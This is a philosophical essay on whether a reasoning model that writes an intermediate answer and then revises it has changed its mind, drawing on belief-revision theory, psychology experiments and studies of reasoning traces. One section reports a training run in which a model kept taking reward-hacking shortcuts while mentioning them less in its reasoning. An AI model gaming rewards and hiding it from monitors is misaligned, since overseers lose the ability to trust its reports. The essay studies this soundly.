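| After "30 / 2 = 15" | 0.05 | 0.95 | $B$ | $B$ | $B$ |

If any shift in credence counts as a change of mind, there are three, including the rise from 0.55 to 0.85, which most people would describe as becoming surer. Counting only large shifts doesn't help much, because which shift is largest depends on how we measure them. The biggest drop in credence is from 0.85 to 0.40, when the model detects the mistake. But Bayesians usually measure the strength of evidence by how much it multiplies the odds. The odds on 12 fall by a factor of 8.5 at that step and by a larger factor, about 12.7, when the model finishes the recount.

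A threshold just above 0.5 in effect picks out the answer with the highest credence. By this standard, the model changes its mind once, when its credence in 12 falls to 0.40 and its credence in 15 becomes higher.

With a threshold of 0.8, the model starts with no belief, comes to believe 12, loses that belief, and then comes to believe 15. It replaces one belief with a conflicting one, but no single step is a revision in the strict sense. The step to the third point in the table is a contraction, because the model gives up 12. The step to the fourth is an expansion, because the model adds 15 when it no longer believes anything that conflicts with it. Someone who thinks that a change of mind is a strict revision therefore has to consider the whole sequence, as in the Levi identity, and not only the step that introduces the new answer.

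With a threshold of 0.9, the model never believed 12. Like Ben, it made up its mind once, at the end. Whether the same credences include a change of mind therefore depends on where we put the threshold. Philosophers who define belief this way agree on little more than that the threshold lies between 0.5 and 1, and some think it varies with the situation.

One principled limit is that, if belief is confidence at or above a threshold, someone can reverse one belief on learning something she already believed. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and a woman is 0.6 confident that it will rain on Saturday and 0.6 confident that a football match will go ahead, but only 0.2 confident that both will happen. She believes that it will rain and that the match will go ahead. If she then learns that it will rain, her confidence in the match drops to 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Her confidence that it is off rises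 to two thirds, so she now believes that it is off.

For a threshold $t$, the credence in the opposite can rise as high as $(1-t)/t$. It is certain to stay below $t$ only if

$$t > \frac{\sqrt{5} - 1}{2} \approx 0.62$$

This number is the inverse of the golden ratio, and Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, call its appearance in their results mysterious. According to *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), the threshold view preserves only one of a group of AGM principles, and only when the threshold is above this number. The limit makes the choice of threshold less arbitrary, but it doesn't help with the handshake trace, where thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 are both allowed and lead to opposite verdicts.

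### Changes of mind in the laboratory

Psychologists' rules for counting changes of mind are often looser than the argument's first step. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) defines a decision strictly, as a commitment to a proposition or a plan of action. Three people watched a cloud of moving dots, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and moved a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand started moving. Usually the hand went straight to a target, but sometimes it headed for one and then curved round to the other. The researchers counted a change of mind if the path swept out more than 0.1 cm² on the side away from the final target. By this rule, they counted changes of mind in only 2 trials in 400 when the dots' direction was obvious.

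The hand's first heading is taken as a sign of the earlier commitment, but it could be a slip, like Ella's. To check, the researchers looked at random fluctuations in the motion of the dots. On trials with a change of mind, the fluctuations just before the hand moved tended to favour the target it finally reached. This suggests the person was responding to late evidence and not just correcting a clumsy movement. The evidence that they had a reason for their first choice is weaker, because the early fluctuations on those trials favoured it, but not by a statistically significant amount.

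Resulaj and colleagues explain the reversals with a model in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, and the hand then starts to move. Because seeing and moving take time, the total at that point leaves out the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of what the person saw. The brain adds this evidence after the hand starts moving, and if the total reaches a second bound, the hand turns. For all three people, the second bound was on the opposite side of zero from the first, so they turned only once the total evidence favoured the other side by some margin.

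In a further experiment, participants had to start moving at a beep, whether or not they were ready. In the model of this task, someone can change their mind only if the total has not yet reached a bound, meaning they have not yet accepted the evidence as sufficient. Their hand sets off towards whichever side is ahead. Resulaj and colleagues still call the reversals changes of mind, though these participants resemble Carla more than Ann. Some trials were closer to Ben's case, because the dots appeared so soon before the beep that the first movement reflected no evidence.

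van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, go further. They used four targets, so that a single movement showed both the direction a person had chosen and whether their confidence was high or low. The four participants changed course on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and all of them changed their confidence more often than their direction. The researchers count both as changes of mind. They also found that people needed more contrary evidence to abandon a direction than would have merely tipped the balance. This resistance is what one would expect of a commitment, though the effort of redirecting an arm may explain part of it.

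Some animal experiments study changes of mind without requiring a first choice. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* describes changes in a rat's "provisional decision". The researchers infer a change when a model's running estimate of the evidence crosses from one side to the other before the rat has moved.

A recount in a reasoning trace can count as a change of mind even though it brings no new information about the puzzle. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports that people reversed their judgements about moving dots even when they received no further evidence after their first decision, mostly on trials where they had been slow to respond.

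### The same test for reasoning traces

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, built a similar requirement into a test of reasoning models. They gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures, sounds and the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. After each step of a trace, they recorded the candidate answers, the evidence the model had used, and whether that evidence supported the candidates. Anything that looked like rethinking, such as a "wait" or a new candidate, was a possible "Aha moment". To count as substantive, it had to pass four further tests:

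$$S_k = C_k \, p_k \, t_k \, u_k \, g_k$$

$C_k$ is 1 if passage $k$ looks like rethinking. Each of the other four factors is 1 if the corresponding element is present: a prior reasoning state ($p_k$), an identifiable trigger ($t_k$), a revision of the core of that state ($u_k$), and explicit grounding in evidence ($g_k$). If any factor is 0, the product is 0. The handshake trace would pass because it contains an answer with a calculation behind it, then the observation that each person has five others to greet, and then a new answer based on that observation.

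Between 14.7% and 67.2% of the possible Aha moments passed, depending on the model, and in eight of the 11 models fewer than half passed. So the word "wait" is poor evidence even of a substantive revision in the text. But the "prior reasoning state" is much less than a belief. It consists of what is written in the trace about the candidates and the evidence, and a candidate the model was only trying out could apparently supply it. Dev's notes might pass all four tests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the text cannot establish whether anything changed inside the model, even when it contains no Aha moment.

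Another of their experiments bears more directly on commitment. They took traces in which a model favoured a wrong answer and had encountered evidence against it. The model then continued either with its earlier reasoning in view or with only the puzzle and a standardised statement of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer in 56.7% of cases with the earlier reasoning and 25.0% without it, and Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 47.7% and 9.1%. Removing the earlier reasoning raised the share of correct answers by only 8.3 and 4.5 percentage points, so the models mostly moved to other wrong answers. Something in the earlier reasoning made the models more likely to keep their answers, as a commitment would, but they may only have been continuing the text in front of them.

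### How much the first step can demand

If "commitment" means outright belief, the first step is too strong. A voter who thinks one candidate is probably better, and later thinks the other probably is, has changed her mind even if she was never convinced. A defender could reply that she did believe that the first candidate was *probably* better. But then a model with a credence of 0.6 in 12 also believed that 12 was probably right, so its recount could be a change of mind too.

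The earlier commitment can also be to suspending judgement rather than to a different answer. Someone who has held for years that the evidence leaves the existence of God open, and then becomes convinced that God exists, has changed her mind without ever having been an atheist. AGM treats her like Ben, because her $K$ contained neither "God exists" nor its negation. But unlike Ben, who had not thought about the question, she had already taken a position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement as the three attitudes a person can take.

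The strongest version of the first step that seems true is that people who change their minds must previously have taken a different stand on the question. Requiring only that they were in some different state before would be too weak, since Dev and Ella would then count as changing their minds. The stand can be a belief, a leaning, or a considered judgement that the question is open. It can also be what the philosopher Julia Staffel calls a transitional attitude, one held while still reasoning, provided that it guides the thinking and is more than a trial. To rule out a change of mind, the objector therefore has to show both that the model never believed there were 12 handshakes and that it wasn't leaning towards 12.

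## The intermediate answer as a learned pattern of text

On the deflationary reading, a model writes "the answer is 12" because similar sentences occur at such points in the traces that it imitated or that training rewarded. On this reading, the model doesn't believe that the answer is 12, lean towards it or even treat it as a hypothesis. If so, the recount replaces one string of words with another without revising a belief.

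This is a much stronger claim than that the model learned its wording. People also learn their phrases and still mean them, so evidence that the wording is learned needs to come with evidence that it doesn't express a belief.

There is good evidence that the wording is learned. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where models got the habit of writing "wait", reviews evidence that base models already correct themselves. In one study it covers, reinforcement learning amplified a base model's habits even when the rewards were spurious, so a habit can become more common in training without helping the model find right answers. There are contrary reports, including one of self-verification emerging during the training of a trillion-parameter model, but that report doesn't give how often the base model used such wording.

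Further training can also make a model write admissions of error more often. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to learn from their mistakes. On the AIME 2024 problems, the resulting model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for a baseline model, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. *Reflective Recovery* interprets these increases as a sign that the model monitors its reasoning and recovers from errors. But a model trained on examples of admitted mistakes might write more admissions even if it doesn't notice more mistakes, so phrase counts alone can't show whether its monitoring improved.

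### The argument in full

The deflationary argument can be set out like this:

1. A model writes "the answer is 12" because training made such sentences likely at such points.
2. The training consisted of imitating text and of rewards for correct final answers. Nothing in it checked whether the model had any attitude to an intermediate answer.
3. If nothing in training checked for the attitude, the sentence does not express one.
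4. There is no other reason to credit the model with an attitude to 12.
5. So no attitude to 12 lies behind the sentence.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, and premise 2 fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward depended on the final answer and the format. Premise 3 is more doubtful. A model might reach more correct final answers if it wrote "the answer is 12" only when its working supported 12. Rewarding final answers would then favour that connection, even if intermediate answers were never rewarded directly. Similarly, a carpenter who is paid only for a straight table still usually makes accurate pencil marks, because she cuts along them.

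Whether this happens is an empirical question. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning giving models an incentive to produce faithful traces were "not very high". Imitation could also create some connection, because people who write "the answer is" in worked solutions mostly believe the answer, and they write it after working that supports it. A model that imitates them well has to learn which number the working supports.

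This last point also limits how much a pattern of words can explain. "The answer is" may be a stock phrase, but the "12" that follows depends on the question. If the question had been about eight people and the model had made the same mistake, it would have written 24. Something in the model has to produce the number that fits there, even if it only copies the result of the division just before it. The deflationist can accept this and still hold that producing a number is not an attitude to it, but then the argument depends mostly on premise 4.

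Kambhampati, who calls traces "mumblings", suggests how they could help without meaning anything. In his account, a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training text, which is somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning. The trace adds words to the context that make a good answer easier to retrieve, much as people mutter to themselves to jog their memory. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. In an experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. A third study, on open reasoning models, found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematics questions.

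These results show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but they don't show that the traces of today's reasoning models are meaningless. If up to 60% of the steps have little effect, at least 40% have more, and the "12" in the handshake trace could be in either group. Every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blamed one well-known set of critical results, from Apple, on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

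### "There are 12 handshakes, but I don't believe it"

Premise 3 relies on some idea of when a sentence expresses an attitude. One traditional test comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who pointed out in 1942 that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker implies having a belief and then denies having it.

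Saying something and adding "but I don't believe that" is absurd only if the speaker is asserting it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give the example of a pupil who reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". Writing "the answer is 12" in a trace presents the model as believing 12 if it is like asserting, but not if it is like reading aloud. Other acts fall in between. Zheng and colleagues mention guessing, which commits the speaker in a different way from asserting, and they note that philosophers still debate whether a language model can assert anything.

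In one of their examples, a woman on a glass skywalk has seen the inspection results and watched people cross safely, but she steps back and still expects the glass to give way. She has grounds for saying "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Someone who gets 12 from a calculation and distrusts it is in a similar position. It is ordinary to write "That gives 12, but I don't believe it," because "that gives 12" reports the result of a calculation without endorsing it. So the exact wording of an intermediate answer matters, at least if the model uses words as people do.

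Zheng and colleagues tested whether 12 models understand the link between assertion and belief. They selected 200 simple statements generated by a language model and turned each into a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), an ordinary sentence and a contradiction. They then asked the models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say each one. Overall, the models, like people, accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least. Paraphrasing the Moorean sentences did not make the models more willing to accept them. Having Robin read the statement from a worksheet raised acceptance of the Moorean sentences by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't, but raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points. The models were therefore not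 just recognising a familiar string of words.

The researchers then looked for the source of these judgements. They described 12 situations, which differed in what Robin had seen, what she believed and whether she was asserting anything, and asked each model how likely she was to say various sentences in each one. They also asked which situation Robin was likely to be in, given that she had said a particular sentence. If a model works out what Robin meant from what a speaker would say in each situation, its answers to the two questions should match.

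The models' predictions and explanations mostly did not match. Suppose Robin checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it is open. Most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't closed, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. Yet when told that she had said it, they treated this situation as a likely explanation. Without reasoning, the models made this kind of error in 2% to 34% of the relevant situations, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to between 27% and 58%.

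The reasoning traces suggest a reason. When the sentence came without context, the models rejected it in 70% of the traces by citing a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their traces. No trace contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

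This gives the deflationist some support, since it suggests that a model can handle talk about belief correctly by recalling a rule. But the models were judging Robin's sentences, and the experiment did not test whether they believe what they write themselves. Most people follow a norm of assertion without being able to state one or having heard of Moore's paradox. The deflationist also has to be careful with the traces, because if they are only patterns of text, a trace that cites a rule is poor evidence that the model used it. Zheng and colleagues treat the traces as further behaviour to explain, not as evidence of the mechanism.

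### Second thoughts that do not help

If "wait" expressed a real doubt, we might expect it to lead to better answers fairly often. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this on more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used, and saved copies at regular intervals. Each copy attempted cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 mathematics problems, or Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides cars on a grid to free one of them. A program searched the traces for words such as "wait" and "actually", and GPT-4o then judged whether the model had really changed its strategy.

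Such shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces. In the smallest model, which produced most of the data, 2.57% of the traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without one. That looks damning, but the comparison pools three very different tasks:

| Task (smallest model) | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
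| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

About five in every six shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift, and this lowers the pooled accuracy of traces with shifts. On crosswords, traces with shifts were right more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for clue difficulty. In mathematics, traces with shifts were still about 8 percentage points less accurate after the same adjustment for difficulty. Shifts did not become reliably more useful during training.

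D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also measured the models' uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. The researchers averaged the entropy over the text and looked at the most uncertain fifth of the traces, where reconsidering should help most. Spontaneous shifts did not reliably help in those traces either.

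They then prompted the model to reconsider by running it again after it had answered, with the added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, accuracy across all problems rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been more uncertain. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour.

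This result partly supports the deflationist. When a researcher supplies the "wait", it can't be a report of the model's doubt, yet the text that follows may look just like a spontaneous second thought. But the cue also led to many more right answers in mathematics, so the text that followed helped produce them.

The researchers trained only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for at most 1,000 steps. They also checked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on mathematics, and again found no consistent benefit from shifts. More importantly for intermediate answers, they counted changes of strategy, so the 6.31% does not estimate how often models replace an answer. The handshake trace replaces 12 with 15 but uses the same method throughout, so it might not count as a shift. A trace that abandoned algebra for a diagram before reaching any answer would count.

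*First Try Matters* (2025) addresses that question more directly, because it separates the reasoning that leads to a trace's first candidate answer from the reasoning after it. Across eight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, the later reasoning mostly confirmed the first answer and seldom corrected it. Training on examples with more reflection made the models' first answers more accurate but did not make the models better at correcting mistakes.

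In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied passages that only reaffirm what the model has already written. In one example, the model has to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. It writes "wait" twice, works through the problem again and endorses 4,320 with "Yes, that's correct." The correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. When the researchers ran the model four times from the second "Wait", it reflected again in one run and went straight to the total in the other three.

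The model generally gave lower probabilities to the opening words of these reaffirming passages than to those of other reflections. Liu and colleagues therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. Without retraining, this shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with nearly the same accuracy. Many uses of "wait" seem to be a verbal habit that the model could have skipped. However, the low probability shows only that the model could easily have continued without reflecting, not that it was unsure of its answer, let alone that it had no attitude toward it.

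### Training the words without the conduct

A case at Google shows more directly that training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour to match. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in the forum series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google looked at how often the model mentioned its "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

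Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the fall.

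If training can remove the words "I'll take a shortcut" and leave the shortcut, it could presumably also add or remove "the answer is 12" without affecting how the model treats 12. That is a good reason not to trust the sentence on its own. But the case fits badly with the conclusion that the words correspond to nothing in the model, because the model kept taking shortcuts after it stopped mentioning them. It also counts against premise 3, because the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks at the start of the run. Its words matched its conduct fairly well until training weakened the match.

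### Bad revisions are still revisions

Much of this evidence concerns whether second thoughts are useful, but a change of mind doesn't have to be useful. A student who replaces a right answer with a wrong one on an exam has still changed her mind. If she checks a correct answer three times, she wastes time, but she may well believe the answer throughout. The reaffirming passages that Liu and colleagues suppress are therefore compatible with commitment to the answer, and may even be what commitment would look like.

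Shifts may also be linked to wrong answers because a model is more likely to write "wait" when its working has already gone wrong. Similarly, people who visit a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't, but this isn't evidence against doctors. Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove this difficulty, because some attempts go worse than others. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe the shifts as symptoms of unstable behaviour, but a thinker whose behaviour is unstable can still have real attitudes that change too often.

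Their own data make it harder to say that shifts express doubt. Higher entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift on crosswords, as we would expect if "wait" reflected uncertainty, but cut the odds by about 40% in mathematics. Entropy averaged over a whole text is a crude measure, though, because it includes uncertainty about phrasing even when the model is confident in its answer. There is more direct evidence that a model's internal confidence affects whether it backtracks, and that the answer readable from its activations sometimes changes around the time of a visible revision.

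None of this shows that the model had an attitude to 12 in particular. After writing "The answer is 12", the model in the handshake trace never uses the number again. It goes back to the six people and starts counting from there. It would do the same whether it had accepted 12 and then had doubts or had written 12 down only to test it.

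## The intermediate answer as a hypothesis under test

A model that writes "The answer is 12. Wait, let me check" may have put 12 forward as a hypothesis, an answer it means to test and doesn't yet take as true. If 12 fails the test, the model drops it.

### Guessing, supposing, accepting and endorsing

A hypothesis is one of several attitudes that resemble belief. These attitudes differ in whether people can adopt them at will, how much evidence they need, and whether people use them as premises in further reasoning.

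Most philosophers think belief is not voluntary. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, remarks that he can't just decide to believe that the Blue Jays will win the pennant. But we can suppose anything, including things we know to be false. A mathematician who wants to prove that √2 is irrational starts by supposing it is a fraction, and reasons from that until she reaches a contradiction.

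A guess is an answer picked from the alternatives on whatever evidence there is. People don't usually reason from their guesses. For example, someone who guesses that a coin will land heads doesn't make plans that assume it will.

Someone testing a hypothesis reasons from it only to find consequences to check. For example, if there were 12 handshakes among six people and everyone took part equally, each person would have shaken hands 4 times. But each person shakes hands with five others, so 12 is wrong. The model in the handshake trace simply recounts instead of testing 12 this way.

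The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as a policy, which Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, describes as a commitment to act in a certain way. Someone who accepts a claim includes it among their premises in a particular context, whether or not they feel it to be true. In one of Alston's examples, the captain of a football defence accepts that the other team will run up the middle and lines up his players accordingly, though he isn't sure it will. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person can reasonably accept something in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere supposition.

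Other philosophers use "acceptance" more broadly. Robert Stalnaker uses it for any way of treating a claim as true, including believing it and assuming it for the sake of argument. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) similarly count believing, assuming and imagining as kinds of acceptance. In this broad sense, a model could accept the answer 12 while only trying it out.

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that researchers should take an attitude he calls endorsement towards their favoured theories. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn off predators. Ellie agrees that this is more likely, but she pursues the neglected theory that the moths use their colours to signal to each other. She asserts and defends this theory, reasons from it and plans her research around it. She sticks with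 it when contrary evidence appears, although outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

| Attitude | Can we adopt it at will? | What evidence does it need? | Do we use it as a premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, as usually understood | Not directly | Enough to make it likely | Yes |
| Supposition | Yes | None | Yes, until we drop it |
| Guess | Usually | Very little | Usually not |
| Hypothesis | Yes | It must be possible | Only to find consequences to check |
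| Acceptance, in Cohen's sense | Yes | Some reason to rely on it | Yes, in a particular context |
| Endorsement | Yes | It must be a live option | Yes, within a field of research |

The intermediate answer of 12 seems closer to a working hypothesis than to endorsement or to acceptance in Cohen's sense. Alston thinks that adopting a working hypothesis takes less than acceptance. The model drops the answer as soon as a problem appears, which doesn't look like endorsement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of acceptance, people decide to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled, whereas the model goes straight on to check.

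Some of these distinctions are hard to apply to a model. For example, it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to adopt an attitude at will. A rough substitute is to ask whether an instruction is enough to produce the attitude. If a user tells a model to suppose that the answer is 12, it will work out what follows, but telling it to believe that the answer is 12 gives it no reason to think so.

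Alston also holds that acceptance brings most of the same dispositions as belief, such as saying yes when asked and drawing consequences. The main difference is that believers tend to feel that the claim is true, and we have no good way to check whether a model feels this. So even if a model relied on 12 consistently, we might not be able to tell from its behaviour whether it believed 12 or only accepted it.

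### Belief as a best guess

Guessing and believing may be closer than the table suggests. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín, 2022) argues that to think something is roughly to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and that there are strong reasons to regard thinking and believing as the same thing. For instance, it sounds incoherent to say "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is."

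Suppose A holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who will win, "I think A will" is a reasonable reply, even though A will probably lose. It is still reasonable if A holds 10 tickets out of 1,000 and everyone else holds one, so Holguín concludes that a person can rationally think something while being almost certain it is false.

What someone thinks also depends on the question. Say a model has a credence of 0.40 in 12 handshakes, 0.35 in 15 and 0.25 in 10. Its best guess about how many handshakes there are is 12, but its best guess about whether there are 12 is no, because its credence in the other two answers adds up to 0.60. A researcher who stopped the trace and asked both questions might get "12" and "no", and on Holguín's view the two replies would be consistent.

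Holguín allows some choice about what to think. A guess can include one answer or several, but if it includes an answer, it must also include every other answer that is at least as likely. With these credences, the model could rationally think that the answer is 12, that it is 12 or 15, or only that it is one of the three, but not that it is 15, or that it is 12 or 10. Two thinkers with identical credences can therefore think different things, so we might not know what a model thought even if we measured its credences perfectly.

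On this view, a model can believe an answer while testing it. If 12 was its best guess, it believed 12, and replacing 12 with 15 was a change of mind. But a model might put forward an answer it didn't favour, perhaps because the answer was easy to check. In that case the answer would be a hypothesis but not a belief.

On this view, belief has a much smaller role than most philosophers expect, because people don't assert their best guesses outright or rely on them as premises. If a model believed 12 only in this sense, asking it how long the handshakes would take at ten seconds each would be a poor test of whether it did. *Strong belief is ordinary*, a reply to the work that Holguín builds on, argues that even if "believe" is a weak word in everyday English, the stronger notion that philosophers study is also part of common sense.

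If a leaning is enough for a change of mind, a best guess should be too, so insisting on the stronger notion wouldn't help a sceptic about changes of mind much.

### When a check is a test

A passage that begins "let me check" tests an answer only if other answers are still open, the answer could fail the check, and the reasoner would change the answer if it failed.

Testing an answer is compatible with believing it. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, someone about to climb a ladder believes that it is stable but checks it anyway, because a fall would be serious. A model might likewise believe 12 and check it because training rewarded traces that caught mistakes. So even if we could show that the recount was a real test, that wouldn't show that the model was only trying out 12.

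Working out the result by a second method is often a good test. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which sorts the kinds of reflection found in traces, gives a geometry example. The model tries a value of 42, which makes the area of a triangle 588. It then finds the area of a related shape with the shoelace formula, which gives a polygon's area from its corners' coordinates, and gets 288, "which matches". If the formula had given 300, the model would have had reason to doubt the value of 42.

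In the handshake problem, the model could check its answer of 12 by imagining people arriving one at a time and shaking hands with everyone already there. That gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 handshakes. The second method reveals the error because it doesn't use the mistaken 4. But two methods can share a mistake. If the question had said seven people and the model had misread it as six, both methods would give 15, and the check would miss the error.

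Restating the same steps is a much weaker test. Suppose the model had written, "Each person greets 4 others, 6 × 4 = 24, and half of 24 is 12, so yes, 12." This might catch a multiplication error, unless the model was just copying the lines above, but it couldn't reveal that the 4 was wrong.

A check can also fail to change the reasoning that follows. *FoE* (2026), which studies how errors spread through reasoning traces, describes "fake corrections", where the model makes superficial edits to the text but keeps the same faulty logic. Sometimes models leave an error uncorrected. Both problems are more common in later solutions than in a trace's first one.

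Reflection also becomes rarer and shallower after the first solution. In one Qwen model, it was 62.5% less frequent and 68.2% less complete in the last solution than in the first. Less complete means that the model more often began to question something and then resumed its reasoning too early. A check that the model abandons halfway can't count against the answer. These findings suggest that models do much of their serious checking before they state any answer, when they are testing steps rather than a candidate answer such as 12.

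### How often first answers change

*First Try Matters* provides the most evidence on what happens to intermediate answers. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models and used a language model to find every line that stated a candidate answer. Human annotators checked a sample of 426 candidates and judged about 94% to be correctly identified. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

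The researchers called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. On average, final answers were more accurate than first answers by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. For these gains, the models used between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer.

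Most of the models in this study got about 80% or more of their first answers right, so even a good check would have left most of those answers unchanged. The models may therefore have been testing their answers even though they rarely changed them.

The researchers' counting method also makes changes look rarer, because it treats every restatement of an answer as a new candidate. If a trace gives 12 once and then 15 five times, four of its five reflections leave the answer unchanged, so 80% count as confirmations even though the model replaced its first answer.

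### What a gain of two points can hide

To find out whether models test their answers, we need to know how often they replace the wrong ones. Imagine a model that answers 100 questions and gets 80 right at first and 82 right in the end. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and $s$ the share of right first answers that it spoils. The final accuracy is then

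$$a' = a + (1 - a)\,r - a\,s$$

With $a = 0.80$ and $a' = 0.82$, this gives $r = 0.10 + 4s$. Very different kinds of checking can therefore produce the same gain:

| Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 80 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 82 |
| 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 82 |
| 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 |
| 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 82 |

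A model in the top row misses nine out of ten mistakes, while one in the bottom row corrects every mistake but also changes many right answers to wrong ones. Even a perfect checker would leave 80 of the 100 answers unchanged, because they were already right.

Corrections alone don't prove that the model tested its answers, either. Suppose it solved 100 problems twice from scratch and kept its second answers, with an 80% chance of being right each time. On average, it would correct 16 of the 20 wrong answers and spoil 16 of the 80 right ones, so its accuracy would stay at 80%. A gain in overall accuracy is better evidence, because it means the model did more than try again with the same chance of success. But its later attempts may have been better for some reason other than testing.

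The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report set a minimum on how many wrong answers the models corrected. We can find it by dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong, which amounts to assuming that the model spoiled no right answers. For Qwen3-8B, the results are:

| Problem set | First answers right | Final answers right | Wrong first answers corrected, at least |
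|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |

The same calculation on each model's average accuracy gives minimums between about 7% and 19%. These are well above the 2% of reflections that turn a wrong answer into a right one, but most mistakes could still go uncorrected.

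The 67% for MATH-500 is based on only 39 wrong first answers out of 500, with a net gain of 26 answers. If the language model misidentified about 6% of the candidates, some of those 39 may not have been real answers.

To settle the matter, we would need to know how many traces with a wrong first answer ended with a different answer, and how many traces with a right first answer did. The first number should include changes from one wrong answer to another. A test can correctly reject a wrong answer of 12 even if the model then settles on 14, which is also wrong, but this change doesn't affect accuracy. Kang and colleagues labelled every candidate in order, so their data should contain both numbers, but their main breakdown pools reflections from all traces.

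They do report something close to this for small models they trained themselves. When such a model's current candidate was wrong, the next one was right between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time. The rate didn't improve when more of the training traces contained a successful correction. This rate is for each new candidate, though, and a trace can contain several. If a model had four attempts to correct a mistake, each with a 5% chance of success, it would succeed in about 19% of traces.

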